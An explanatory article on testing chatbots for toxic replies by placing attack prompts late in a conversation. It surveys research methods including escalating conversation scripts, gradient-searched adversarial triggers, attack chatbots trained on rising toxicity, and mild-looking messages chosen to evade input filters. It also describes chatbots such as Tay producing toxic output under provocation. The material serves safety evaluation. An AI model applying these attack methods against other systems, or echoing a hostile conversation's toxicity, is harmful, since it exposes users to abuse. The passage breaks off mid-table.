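# Eliciting toxic replies with attack prompts placed late in a conversation

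## What a late-turn toxicity test is

A late-turn toxicity test takes a prompt that a chatbot answers acceptably when it is sent alone, puts it at the end of a conversation, and checks whether the reply becomes offensive, insulting, hateful or threatening. Safety researchers run these tests because people hold conversations with chatbots, but the older toxicity datasets consist of single prompts. The central experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

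A late-turn toxicity test compares a chatbot's reply to a prompt sent alone with its reply to the same prompt sent late in a conversation, and repeats this over many prompts and conversations. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot to describe the supporters of a rival football club in one sentence and get a bland reply about scarves and singing. The tester then starts a new conversation and spends four messages trading jokes about the club, each a little rougher than the last, before sending the original request word for word as the fifth message. The chatbot may reply as blandly as before, or it may keep up the tone of the conversation and insult the supporters.

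In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) sent five messages to DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit threads, first separately and then as one conversation. They scored the replies with Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. None of the five messages drew a toxic reply when sent alone, but the reply to the last message rose from 0.341 alone to 0.666 in the conversation. The reply to the second message, however, fell from 0.450 to 0.175. This was a single dialogue, and DialoGPT generates text partly at random, so another run could have come out differently.

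### What the model reads before it replies

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it. The user's messages are u_1, u_2 and so on, and the replies are r_1, r_2 and so on. The target model is the one the tester is trying to provoke.

Before each reply, software joins all the earlier messages into one long text, with markers that show who wrote what, and the chat model continues that text. The model keeps no separate record of the conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for language models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. Commercial services work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on Claude models normally send the full conversation with every request, though a beta feature can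 store it on Anthropic's side instead.

The reply in turn k is therefore a sample from the distribution

p(r_k | u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, …, u_k)

The bar means "given", and everything between it and u_k is the dialogue history, which consists of all earlier messages from both sides. (Many products also put standing instructions before u_1, which the notation leaves out.) In the no-history control, the tester sends only the last message and so samples from p(r | u_k). Both cases use the same model and differ only in the text before the reply.

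Since each reply is a sample, one toxic reply proves only that such a reply is possible. The quantity of interest is a difference between two probabilities. If tox(r) is the toxicity score of a reply and 0.5 is the cut-off, the effect of the history is

P(tox(r_k) ≥ 0.5 | u_1, r_1, …, u_k) − P(tox(r_k) ≥ 0.5 | u_k)

A positive value means the history made a toxic reply more likely. Estimating this value requires repeated samples on both sides of the comparison, or many different conversations.

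The history contains the model's own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Two runs with identical user messages can diverge after r_1, because each run's first reply becomes input to its second. A tester can check whether those replies matter by replacing them and keeping the user messages fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the user messages from 2,973 finished conversations and replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score on the final answer rose by 0.027 on a normalised scale. That effect is small, and the study used tasks such as coding and arithmetic, so it doesn't tell us about toxicity. It does show that a model's earlier replies can affect its later ones even when the user's messages stay the same.

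An attack turn is a user message that the tester has written or chosen to draw a toxic reply. Final-turn insertion puts the attack in the last user message, u_k, after harmless or preparatory messages u_1 to u_(k−1). Some designs use the last two or three user messages for attacks. If u_4 and u_5 are both attack turns, the history the model reads before writing r_5 already includes r_4, a response to an attack. Some multi-turn tests place the attack earlier. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022), for example, it came in the third of ten turns.

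Preparatory messages can be hard to tell apart from the attack. Chen and colleagues drew all five of their messages from a pool generated by an attack program, and the messages in that pool had failed to produce toxic replies when sent individually. The fifth message counts as the attack because it comes last, not because its wording differs from that of the other four.

### Toxicity and harmful compliance

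For most of these studies, toxicity can be defined as offensive, insulting, hateful or threatening language, though the exact definitions vary. Perspective's broad definition covers any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had paid annotators count a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly online chat with a stranger.

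Dinan and colleagues also found that offensiveness depends on the surrounding dialogue, and that a detector does much better when it can use that dialogue. For example, "I completely agree" is harmless by itself but can be vile as an answer to a hateful statement. The history in a late-turn test can therefore affect both what the model writes and how offensive a given reply is.

Harmful compliance occurs when a user asks for something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon, and the model supplies it. This is a different failure from toxicity, since the instructions may be courteous and score near zero for toxicity. A model could also refuse a dangerous request but insult the user, which would pass a compliance test and fail a toxicity test. The two failures overlap when a user asks outright for hateful text and the model writes it.

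Many evaluations do not separate insults from dangerous help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit, used a language model as judge and gave it three labels, one of which covered assistance with "toxic, harmful, or discriminatory content" of any kind. A count of that label therefore combines the two.

Recent multi-turn work mostly concerns harmful requests. *MultiBreak* (2026) collects more than 10,000 multi-turn jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. It starts from a list of harmful intents and reports attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. *SafeMT* (2025) compares eight safety benchmarks, four of them multi-turn. The metrics it lists for them are usually attack success and refusal rates, and none is a toxicity score.

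Some of this newer evidence probably applies to toxicity, particularly the methods for building conversations, but the rates are less likely to. Someone seeking dangerous instructions must eventually ask for them, which gives a safety-trained model a chance to recognise the request, whereas a toxicity test can end with a question that contains nothing to refuse.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) provides some direct evidence that the two weaknesses can vary separately. It reports tests of models steered towards emotions such as joy or anger. The "joyful" models were much easier to jailbreak than neutral ones, yet less likely to produce toxic terms even after a successful jailbreak. Steered models are unusual, and the toxicity test itself relied on jailbroken cases. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about applying findings on one weakness to the other, but it doesn't show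 how much the two differ in ordinary use.

### From Tay to multi-turn tests

The problem became widely known through Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Many of the offensive posts came from people who simply told Tay to repeat after them, a very crude kind of attack turn. Microsoft had also designed Tay to learn from the people it talked to. Late-turn tests study a narrower case in which the model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so earlier messages can affect its replies only through the text it reads.

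Systematic measurement began with single prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) split 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had five language models, including GPT-3, continue the first halves. It sampled 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each prompt. Depending on the model, the probability that at least one was toxic ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.60 for non-toxic prompts.

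Those last figures are less dramatic than they look because the model had 25 chances to fail on each prompt. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of under 3% per try would be enough to produce a figure of 0.5. The prompts were also sentence fragments, with no user or surrounding conversation.

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) studied toxic replies from two chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. They sampled a million comments from 4chan's politics board, a forum known for abuse, and another million from Reddit. They sent each comment to both chatbots as a lone message and used Perspective to score the message and the reply. They then sorted the exchanges into four groups by whether the message and the reply were toxic. They were interested in the group where a non-toxic message got a toxic reply.

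| Share of all exchanges, 4chan messages | BlenderBot-small | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic message, toxic reply | 5.21% | 2.68% |
| Toxic message, toxic reply | 3.17% | 4.30% |
| Non-toxic message, non-toxic reply | 66.64% | 69.15% |
| Toxic message, non-toxic reply | 24.98% | 23.87% |

BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot were both more likely to give a toxic reply to a toxic message than to a non-toxic one. BlenderBot-small did so for about 11% of toxic messages and 7% of non-toxic ones, and TwitterBot for about 15% and 4%. Non-toxic messages still accounted for more of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies, partly because there were more of them. With Reddit comments, non-toxic messages that got toxic replies made up a much smaller share of all exchanges, between 0.45% and 1.46% depending on the forum and the chatbot.

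Si and colleagues then trained a small language model, GPT-2, on the non-toxic messages that had drawn toxic replies, and used the resulting system, ToxicBuddy, to write 3,000 new ones. The share of non-toxic messages that drew toxic replies rose from 2.68% to 23.47% against TwitterBot but fell from 5.21% to 2.70% against BlenderBot-small, so training on successful messages did not always help. Against three chatbots not used in the training, the messages written for TwitterBot drew toxic replies 3.27% to 8.27% of the time. The worry is that a filter screening only the user's messages for abuse would let most of these through.

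All of this work concerned a single message and a single reply. Si and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work. Chen and colleagues studied them a year later, reusing messages that had failed to elicit toxic replies when sent alone and training an attack chatbot to hold whole conversations. By then, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contained messages from people who had tried to lure chatbots into unsafe replies.

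Newer chatbots are far more capable than BlenderBot or DialoGPT, but they still produce toxic replies. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with several current chatbots, between 3.0% and 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic reply from the model, depending on the detection method. These figures don't show how many of the replies were provoked or whether earlier turns contributed. Provocation may play a part, since *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a hand-examined sample of highly toxic outputs, the response often repeated the kind of toxicity in the prompt. If models mirror a whole conversation the way they mirror a prompt, earlier turns could matter a good deal, but single-prompt data can't show whether they do.

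### What a test has to settle

The designer of a late-turn test chooses what comes before the attack. The earlier user messages might be small talk, a real conversation cut short, or questions that steer towards a sensitive topic. The earlier replies don't have to come from the target model, because interfaces like Anthropic's accept assistant messages that the model didn't write. This lets a tester give every model the same history, but each model is then continuing a conversation it didn't take part in.

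The designer also has to choose the kind of attack. An openly abusive final message tests whether the model will reply with abuse of its own, while a non-toxic one, like those Si and colleagues collected, tests whether it will become abusive without being abused first. Pooling the two makes the result hard to interpret, especially if the mix differs between studies.

The tester must also decide which replies to score. Scoring only r_k limits the result to the reply to the final message and makes the no-history control a fair comparison. Counting a conversation as a failure if any reply is toxic gives longer conversations more chances to fail. For example, a model that gives a toxic reply to 2% of messages, regardless of what came before, would produce at least one toxic reply in about 9.6% of five-turn conversations. Comparing that figure with the 2% from single prompts would wrongly suggest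 that conversation history has a large effect.

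## Building the conversation that comes before the attack

Before sending an attack turn, a tester must decide who writes the user's messages, who supplies the replies, how many turns there are, and whether later messages react to what the target has written. These decisions affect how closely the test resembles a real chat, whether others can repeat it, and whether it compares models fairly.

### Who writes the user's messages

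The most direct way to get realistic messages is to have people write them. For the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, paid crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to get unsafe replies from it. The worker wrote first, and each chat ran to 14 messages, or seven user messages with their replies. Xu and colleagues call these 14-turn conversations because they count every message as a turn.

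After each bot reply, the worker guessed how much of the population would consider it unsafe, choosing from almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other annotators later checked the labels. This matters because someone whose job is to provoke the bot isn't a neutral judge of whether it worked.

The dataset contains 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages, about 40% of which are offensive. The bots wrote half of all messages and a third of the offensive ones, so roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive, compared with about half of the workers' messages. Only 952 dialogues have no offensive message from the worker, while 2,446 have three or more. Most of the dataset therefore shows bots under sustained provocation, which differs from inserting an attack in the final turn.

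Google ran a similar exercise for LaMDA, its family of dialogue models (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Testers held some conversations on any topic, some on sensitive topics and some in which they deliberately tried to provoke the bot. In the last kind, they were told to attempt a provocation in every turn. Testers flagged unsafe replies with a thumbs-down button. They stopped after five turns if an unsafe reply had come by then, and after ten if none had come. The unsafe category included misinformation and incomprehensible replies as well as toxicity.

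This stopping rule saves effort, but it makes the length of a conversation depend on its outcome. A conversation goes past five exchanges only if the bot has not given a toxic reply to any of the first five provocations. Comparing long and short conversations would therefore reveal little about the effect of length. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue avoids this problem by using a fixed length.

Human testers can follow up on what a bot has just written in ways that a script can't. But Xu and colleagues found that workers drew more unsafe replies as they completed more tasks, and that the workers who kept coming back had already done better than others on their first task. The rate of unsafe replies measured for a bot therefore depends partly on who tested it and when. Nobody can repeat the same test exactly, and people paid to provoke a bot are not a sample of its ordinary users.

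Templates remove the differences between testers. In *FairMT-Bench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used them to produce about 10,000 conversations with five user messages each. Most of the templates have slots for a social group and a negative trait. For the toxicity part, they took the groups and traits from HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts in which annotators had marked the community concerned and the words that justified their label. One of the benchmark's tables lists 2,019 toxicity conversations, but the figures in another add up to 2,681.

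There are six types of task. In the table below, [group] and [trait] stand for the slots.

| Task | What the earlier turns do | What the last turn asks |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphora Ellipsis | Name [group], ask about its characteristics and their causes, bring in [trait], then switch to pronouns | Whether "they" are more likely to have [trait] |
| Scattered Questions | Describe an incident, ask what sort of person was behind it, then link that person to [trait] and [group] | Why so many similar incidents involve "them" |
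| Jailbreak Tips | Set up a fictional or misleading context in which [trait] seems to fit [group] | Whether the same is true in general |
| Interference from Misinformation | State claims that link [group] to [trait] and tell the model to remember them without replying | Why [group] has [trait], using the earlier messages |
| Negative Feedback | Ask for reasons why [group] has [trait], then keep disputing the model's answers | For the same reasons again |
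| Fixed Format | Ask harmless questions about [group] and require answers in a set layout | A biased question in the same layout |

Fixed Format is the only task whose earlier turns are all harmless. Negative Feedback starts with the attack and repeats it, so it tests persistence more than preparation. An average over all six tasks combines these different setups. The benchmark also counts a final reply as a failure if it agrees with the biased claim, even if its language is polite.

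Some of the last messages make sense only with the history. In a Scattered Questions conversation, for example, the final message refers to a "they" who is identified only in earlier messages. A model that receives the final message alone may give a harmless answer simply because the question makes no sense, and the tester will then overestimate how much the history contributed. To avoid this, the no-history control needs a last message that someone could plausibly send on its own.

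One way to guarantee this is to start with the last message and write the conversation backwards. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACE* to prepare training data for a defence against multi-turn attacks. They selected 600 prompts that touch on sensitive topics but that a model ought to answer, and made each one the final user message. They then generated up to three earlier user messages, with replies, that escalate step by step towards it. These benign conversations were meant to teach a model to keep answering legitimate questions even when the conversation has drifted towards something sensitive.

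The same method would suit a late-turn toxicity test, because the tester starts with the exact prompt needed for the no-history control. The tester can also put several different lead-ins before one prompt and see which of them change the reply. The resulting conversations are somewhat less realistic, because every synthetic message is written to lead to a known ending, whereas real users change the subject and often don't know what they will ask next.

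### Who supplies the replies

Fan and colleagues store only the user messages, and the target model writes all five replies during the test. Only the last reply counts toward the score. This is close to how people use a chatbot, but a model that refuses in the second turn has that refusal in its context for every later reply, while another model might have its own agreement there. The final scores therefore reflect how each model handled the whole conversation.

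The misinformation task is an exception because the user tells the model not to respond in the first four messages. The history therefore consists mainly of the user's claims, so the task provides little evidence about how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

The alternative is to store the replies as well. Xu and colleagues did this with 180 of their dialogues, 30 from each of six bots. They cut each dialogue off partway and had every model under test write the next reply, which three people then judged as safe or not. All the models received the same text, so differences between workers no longer affected the comparison.

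Two versions of BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, show why this matters. One was the standard version, and the other was trained to use fewer gendered words. In the live chats, 29.4% of the standard version's replies were offensive, compared with 40.1% of the other's. On the stored dialogues, the judges rated 45.0% and 44.4% of the replies unsafe, respectively, a difference of one reply in 180. Much of the live gap may have come from the workers rather than the bots, though 180 replies are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the bots. Xu and colleagues warn against using the live rates to evaluate the bots.

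Stored dialogues can favour some models too. The 180 dialogues all came from six versions of BlenderBot, and the workers who talked to them had been looking for BlenderBot's weak points. A version of DialoGPT set to write longer replies supplied none of the dialogues. It did worse than the standard BlenderBot in live chats, where 46.6% of its replies were offensive, but better on the stored dialogues, where 38.3% were unsafe. One would expect this if the stored attacks worked best against BlenderBot. Chance or differences between workers could also explain the reversal, so it doesn't prove that the stored dialogues were unfair, but it is a reason to check where such dialogues came from.

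Thoppilan and colleagues also stored 1,166 of their adversarial dialogues and later fed them to the models as context, so that raters could judge the next reply. Collecting conversations live and then replaying them keeps the human wording and makes the test repeatable. But it loses the human reaction, because the person who wrote the messages was answering a different bot.

A tester can also invent the model's earlier replies. In *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT*, Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues (2024) started from single-turn tests that ask a model to translate a sentence or correct its grammar, and to refuse with a set phrase if the sentence is inappropriate. They then added an invented assistant answer, which is always correct, and a user message that calls that answer wrong and repeats the request. The model passes if it gives the correct answer again.

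There are 272 translation items and 263 grammar items. Nadeau and colleagues chose sentences from both ends of the toxicity scale in RealToxicityPrompts, so the user's complaint pushes the model either to process a toxic sentence or to refuse a harmless one. A model that always gives in would fail both kinds of item, and so would one that always does the opposite of what the invented answer did.

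This design gives every model the same history and ensures that any mistake happens in the final turn. But it can hide an earlier weakness, because a model that would have translated the toxic sentence straight away is shown refusing instead. The test then measures only whether the model abandons an answer it didn't write. Models may also treat such an answer differently from one of their own, since its wording and style can be unlike anything they would produce.

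A tester who wants to learn how a model holds up over a conversation should let it write its own replies. Stored replies, sent unchanged, are better for measuring how a particular history changes the final reply, or for comparing how two models respond to the same history. Running the same test both ways would show how much the model's own replies affect the result.

### How many turns

The conversations described so far range from two to ten turns, and none of this work establishes a best length. Short conversations use less compute and are easier to inspect, but they leave less room for a gradual change of tone. In *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming*, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2024) ran automated conversations of up to five turns and reported average harmfulness at each turn for one model, Mixtral. Additional turns made harmful replies more likely, but the benefit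 to the attacker shrank after the third or fourth turn. This result offers only weak guidance because it comes from one superseded model and measures harmfulness rather than toxicity.

Xu and colleagues also found that unsafe replies became more likely later in a chat, with the odds rising by about 15% with each message in their statistical model. They believe this happened because workers gradually learned the bot's weaknesses, but the growing history could also have contributed. In a live chat, the worker's experience and the bot's history grow together, so these data can't separate the two explanations. Using stored conversations removes the effect of the worker's learning. If a tester sends the same final message after two, four and six stored turns, any change in the reply must come from the stored text or from random sampling.

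However, the model may not receive all of a long conversation. The version of BlenderBot that Xu and colleagues started from had a context limit of 128 tokens and wrote replies of at least 20 tokens. By the seventh turn, the bot's six earlier replies alone would take up at least 120 of those tokens, so the start of the chat had probably dropped out of its context. Current models accept far more text, but some products shorten or summarise long conversations. A tester needs to know how much of the conversation reaches the model, because in a ten-turn test it may receive only the last three turns.

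For part of their training data, Miah and colleagues cut each conversation of T turns into T examples, each ending at a different user message. Testers could do the same to try one conversation at several lengths and see where the replies start to change. But because the examples overlap heavily, ten cut from one conversation carry much less information than ten separate conversations, and an error estimate that treats them as independent will be too small.

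### Fixed scripts and simulated users

In a fixed transcript, the tester writes every user message before the test begins. A simulated user is a language model that writes each message after reading the target's last reply. Before the conversation starts, the tester gives the simulated user a goal g, which the target doesn't see. Turn k then has two steps:

u_k ~ A(g, u_1, r_1, …, u_(k−1), r_(k−1))

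r_k ~ T(u_1, r_1, …, u_(k−1), r_(k−1), u_k)

Here A is the simulated user, T is the target, and ~ means "is sampled from". The simulated user writes u_k from the goal and the conversation so far, the target writes r_k, and both messages go into the history for the next turn. Kour and colleagues stopped this loop after five turns and had a judge model score each reply using the whole conversation as context.

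The earlier football example illustrates the difference. Suppose the tester wants to end by asking for a one-sentence description of [club]'s supporters. The table shows one possible run of each version, with the target writing its own replies in both.

| Slot | Fixed transcript | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| u_1 | Asks how [club] played | Asks how [club] played |
| r_1 | Praises the goalkeeper | Praises the goalkeeper |
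| u_2 | Asks for a joke about [club] | Asks for a joke about the goalkeeper, picking up on r_1 |
| r_2 | Declines and offers a fact about the stadium | Declines and offers a fact about the stadium |
| u_3 | Thanks the target for the joke and asks for another | Asks a question about the stadium |
| r_3 | Points out that it hasn't told a joke | Answers the question |
| u_4 | Sends the final request | Sends the same final request |
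| r_4 | The reply to score | The reply to score |

The third message of the fixed transcript assumes that the target told a joke. Since it didn't, the conversation stops making sense just before the final request. Another target might have told the joke, which would have kept the conversation coherent. The script would then test that target better than the first, even though both received the same user messages. A tester can reduce this problem by writing messages that make sense after almost any reply, or by storing the replies along with the messages. Messages that fit almost any reply tend to make the conversation bland, and stored replies have the same drawbacks as any others the target didn't write.

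The simulated user avoids the misunderstanding because it reads r_2 before writing u_3, but each target then gets a different conversation. Using the same last message for every target, as in the table, makes the targets partly comparable again and allows a no-history control. If the simulated user also writes the last message, the tester has to run a separate control for every conversation, because the final prompts may differ.

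Kour and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much reacting to the model's replies adds to an attack. In two of their setups, the conversation opened with the same harmful question. In one, every later user message was a fixed sentence asking for a different answer. In the other, a simulated user wrote the later messages. The researchers recorded the highest harmfulness score in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged these scores over 100 questions.

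| Target model | Fixed follow-up | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Mixtral | 1.46 | 2.23 |

The simulated user did better against three of the four models, but the gap was large only for Mixtral. The fixed script was a single repeated sentence, which is about as weak as such a script can be. The comparison therefore supports using simulated users to find failures, but it does not show that they beat a carefully written transcript.

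Each model in that table also played the user against itself, so its score depends on both how well it resists and how well it attacks. Kour and colleagues separated these abilities by testing every combination of user and target in another setup, where the simulated user chose its own opening. With Mixtral as the target, the average score was 1.64 when Llama 2 13B played the user and 2.64 when Mixtral did. That difference of 1.00 between users is larger than the difference of 0.81 between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets when Mixtral played the user against both. A low score can mean either a robust target or a weak simulated user, and safety training may make a model worse at playing the user.

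A fair comparison of target models uses the same simulated user, or preferably the same set of several, with every target. Miah and colleagues used different attackers when they collected 4,000 adversarial conversations for their training data. Qwen3-32B attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it, while GPT-4o attacked GPT-OSS-120B. This adds variety to a training set, but it wouldn't be a good way to rank the three targets, because GPT-OSS-120B had a different attacker from the other two.

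Repeating a live test also requires the same version of the simulated user, instructions and sampling settings. In most of their setups, Kour and colleagues had both models pick the most likely token at each step, which removes most of the randomness. But a small change in the target's first reply can still change the rest of the conversation. A fixed transcript is much easier to share and rerun, although the final reply will still vary if the target samples at random.

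Live conversations and fixed scripts can be combined by running the conversations first and saving the user messages as a script. Fan and colleagues' Jailbreak Tips task works roughly like this. GPT-4 wrote the messages with feedback from a target model, but the published dataset contains only the messages, which are now fixed. Later target models therefore receive a script that fits another model's replies.

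Saving only the conversations that worked adds a further bias. Fan and colleagues assembled a smaller set of about 1,000 conversations by choosing those on which six models had failed most often, then tested 15 models on it, including those six. All six had failure rates above 66%, while eight of the other nine were below 58%. Some of the other nine were probably better models, but the selection would have produced a gap even if they weren't. A fair comparison would require choosing the conversations using models that aren't being compared.

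## Writing the attack turns

For Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, paid workers wrote the messages that might draw a toxic reply, but human attackers are expensive and hard to use at scale. Two later studies automated the work. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues used a program to insert a single attack turn into an otherwise ordinary conversation. Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot to write a series of increasingly toxic user messages.

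Both studies attacked DialoGPT, and Chen and colleagues also attacked BlenderBot. The success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the designs are still worth comparing because the studies put the attack in different places and counted success differently.

### One inserted message

Mehrabi and colleagues built on an earlier attack on language models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for universal triggers, short strings of tokens that would make a model fail on any input. With one of these triggers in front of users' text, GPT-2 wrote racist continuations even when the text was harmless.

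Let t be the trigger, Y a set of toxic texts that the attacker wants to make more likely, y_i the i-th token of one of those texts, and θ the model's parameters. In Mehrabi and colleagues' notation, the attacker searches for the t that maximises

f_UAT(t) = Σ_(y in Y) Σ_i log P(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1); t, θ)

The inner sum is the log-probability that the model writes one toxic text after the trigger, and the outer sum adds these log-probabilities over all the toxic texts in Y. Suppose Y contains one two-token text. If the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 after one trigger, the total is log 0.02. If another trigger raises the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4, the total is log 0.12, so the second trigger is better.

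GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^28 possible six-token triggers, too many to test. Wallace and colleagues instead started with a meaningless string, such as one word repeated, and used the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would improve the objective most. They then swapped tokens step by step. This method requires access to the model's parameters, although a trigger they found on the smallest GPT-2 also worked on a larger version.

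Nothing in this objective favours readable text, and the resulting triggers are usually gibberish. A simple check for improbable wording would catch them. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore tried adding a second term, which rewards triggers that the language model itself considers likely:

f_UAT-LM(t) = f_UAT(t) + Σ_(y in Y) Σ_j log P(t_j | t_1, …, t_(j−1), θ)

Here t_j is the j-th token of the trigger. The new term doesn't depend on y, so the outer sum adds it once for each toxic text. For each toxic text y, the two parts add up to log P(y | t) + log P(t) = log P(t, y). The attacker now looks for a trigger that forms a likely passage with the toxic text after it. Toxic text leads naturally into more toxic text, which may be why Mehrabi and colleagues found that the added term made the triggers more toxic as well as more fluent.

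Neither formula includes the dialogue history. The same trigger goes into every conversation, so even a fluent one is likely to be off-topic. Mehrabi and colleagues' third method uses the history in four steps:

1. Run the original trigger search for strings of length one, which gives a collection of single words.
2. Give these words to DialoGPT along with the conversation so far, and let it write ten candidate messages.
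3. Score each candidate for toxicity, usually by averaging three classifiers.
4. Choose one candidate by a fixed rule and send it as the attack turn.

DialoGPT generates each candidate as a continuation of the conversation, so the candidates usually fit the topic. A single trigger word also reduces fluency less than a string of six.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared three rules for the last step. Suppose five candidates have toxicity scores of 0.12, 0.48, 0.55, 0.81 and 0.93, and the toxicity threshold is 0.5. The first rule takes the most toxic candidate (0.93). The second takes the least toxic candidate that reaches the threshold (0.55), or the most toxic candidate if none reaches it. The third takes the least toxic candidate of all (0.12).

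### How well the inserted message worked

The small version of DialoGPT played both sides of 100 ten-turn conversations. Half began with a sentence from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations on mostly neutral topics, and half with a sentence from Reddit on a more sensitive topic. The attack came in the third turn. It worked at least as well after the neutral openings as after the sensitive ones.

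To check how natural the attacks looked, Mehrabi and colleagues measured their perplexity under GPT-2. For a text of n tokens w_1 to w_n, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)))

A perplexity of 39 means that the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 39 equally likely tokens. That was the average for DialoGPT's conversations with no attack. The averages for the attacks were:

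| Attack | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Universal trigger | about 10^7 |
| Universal trigger with the language-model term | about 10^4 |
| Message written from the history, most toxic candidate | about 160 |
| No attack | about 39 |

The language-model term cut the perplexity by a factor of about a thousand, but no one would mistake the resulting text for conversation. Generating the message from the conversation history helped much more. These messages had a perplexity of 160, which is still less predictable than ordinary DialoGPT output, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is a little strong. However, a filter that blocked them would probably block many genuine messages too.

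Mehrabi and colleagues also paid people to rate 100 conversations for each of these three attacks, with three raters per conversation. The raters found the messages written from the history the most fluent and relevant. They judged the reply to the attack toxic in roughly 20% of cases for all three methods. With a margin of error of about eight percentage points for each method, the study could have missed moderate differences between them. Still, making the attack readable doesn't seem to have made it much less effective. When the researchers played the attacker themselves, they got toxic replies in 10% of their attempts.

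The choice of candidate mattered more. The table shows average Perspective scores for the attack messages and for the replies to them.

| Selection rule | Attack message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic candidate | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Least toxic candidate above the threshold | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Least toxic candidate | 0.10 | 0.11 |

More toxic messages drew more toxic replies, as Xu and colleagues had found with human attackers. The 0.39 looks low for a rule that selects toxic messages, but the rule used the average of three classifiers, whereas the table uses Perspective alone. The fallback may also have applied in some conversations. The comparison is fairly well controlled because all three rules select from candidates produced by the same method, although a more toxic candidate may also differ in subject.

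Mild messages sometimes worked too. In one variant, the attacker picked the least toxic candidate message each time, using only Perspective's scores. None of its messages scored above 0.14, yet the most toxic reply scored 0.64. A toxicity filter on the user's messages would have been unlikely to block that attack.

*ShareChat* reports some sign of the same relationship in newer chatbots. On ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, conversations in which the user's messages were more toxic on average also tended to have more toxic replies. The rank correlation between the two averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.66, depending on the platform and the toxicity detector. This doesn't show that toxic messages cause toxic replies. For example, a user who asks for a translation of an insulting text will raise both averages without provoking the chatbot.

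### A series that escalates

Chen and colleagues began with a pilot, which produced the five-message DialoGPT conversation described earlier. They used three sets of ten messages from Si and colleagues' ToxicBuddy, all of which had failed to elicit toxic replies when sent alone. They made 50 random five-message sequences from these sets and sent every sequence to DialoGPT-medium and two sizes of BlenderBot.

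They then compared the conversations that produced a toxic reply with those that didn't. The clearest difference was a wider gap between the score of a message and the score of its reply in the conversations that turned toxic. The change in toxicity from one turn to the next differed little between the two groups. The average toxicity of the user's messages also differed little, except with DialoGPT, where it was higher in the conversations that turned toxic.

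Chen and colleagues concluded that messages in rising order of toxicity work better than messages in random order. The pilot is weak evidence for this, because all the sequences were random and no set of messages was sent in both orders. Another weakness is that the gap between message and reply depends partly on the replies, which the comparison is meant to explain.

The next step was to build escalation into an attacker, as Chen and colleagues did with their chatbot ToxicChat. A separate dataset, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has the same name. It contains 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, each labelled for toxicity.

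The attack chatbot is a copy of DialoGPT-medium that Chen and colleagues trained further on 1,000 artificial conversations. Each conversation has ten sentences, five for each speaker. The sentences come from about 1.8 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and they don't answer each other. During training, the model learns to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Since the sentences have little else in common, the main pattern it can learn is how toxicity changes from one sentence to the next.

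Chen and colleagues tried two ways of sorting the sentences. In the full sort, they divided the comments into ten bands by toxicity, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0, and took one sentence from each band in rising order. In the split sort, they took the user's five messages from the five non-toxic bands and the five replies from the toxic ones, again in rising order. The table shows the pattern, with each band's midpoint as the sentence's score.

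| Turn | Full sort: message | Full sort: reply | Split sort: message | Split sort: reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
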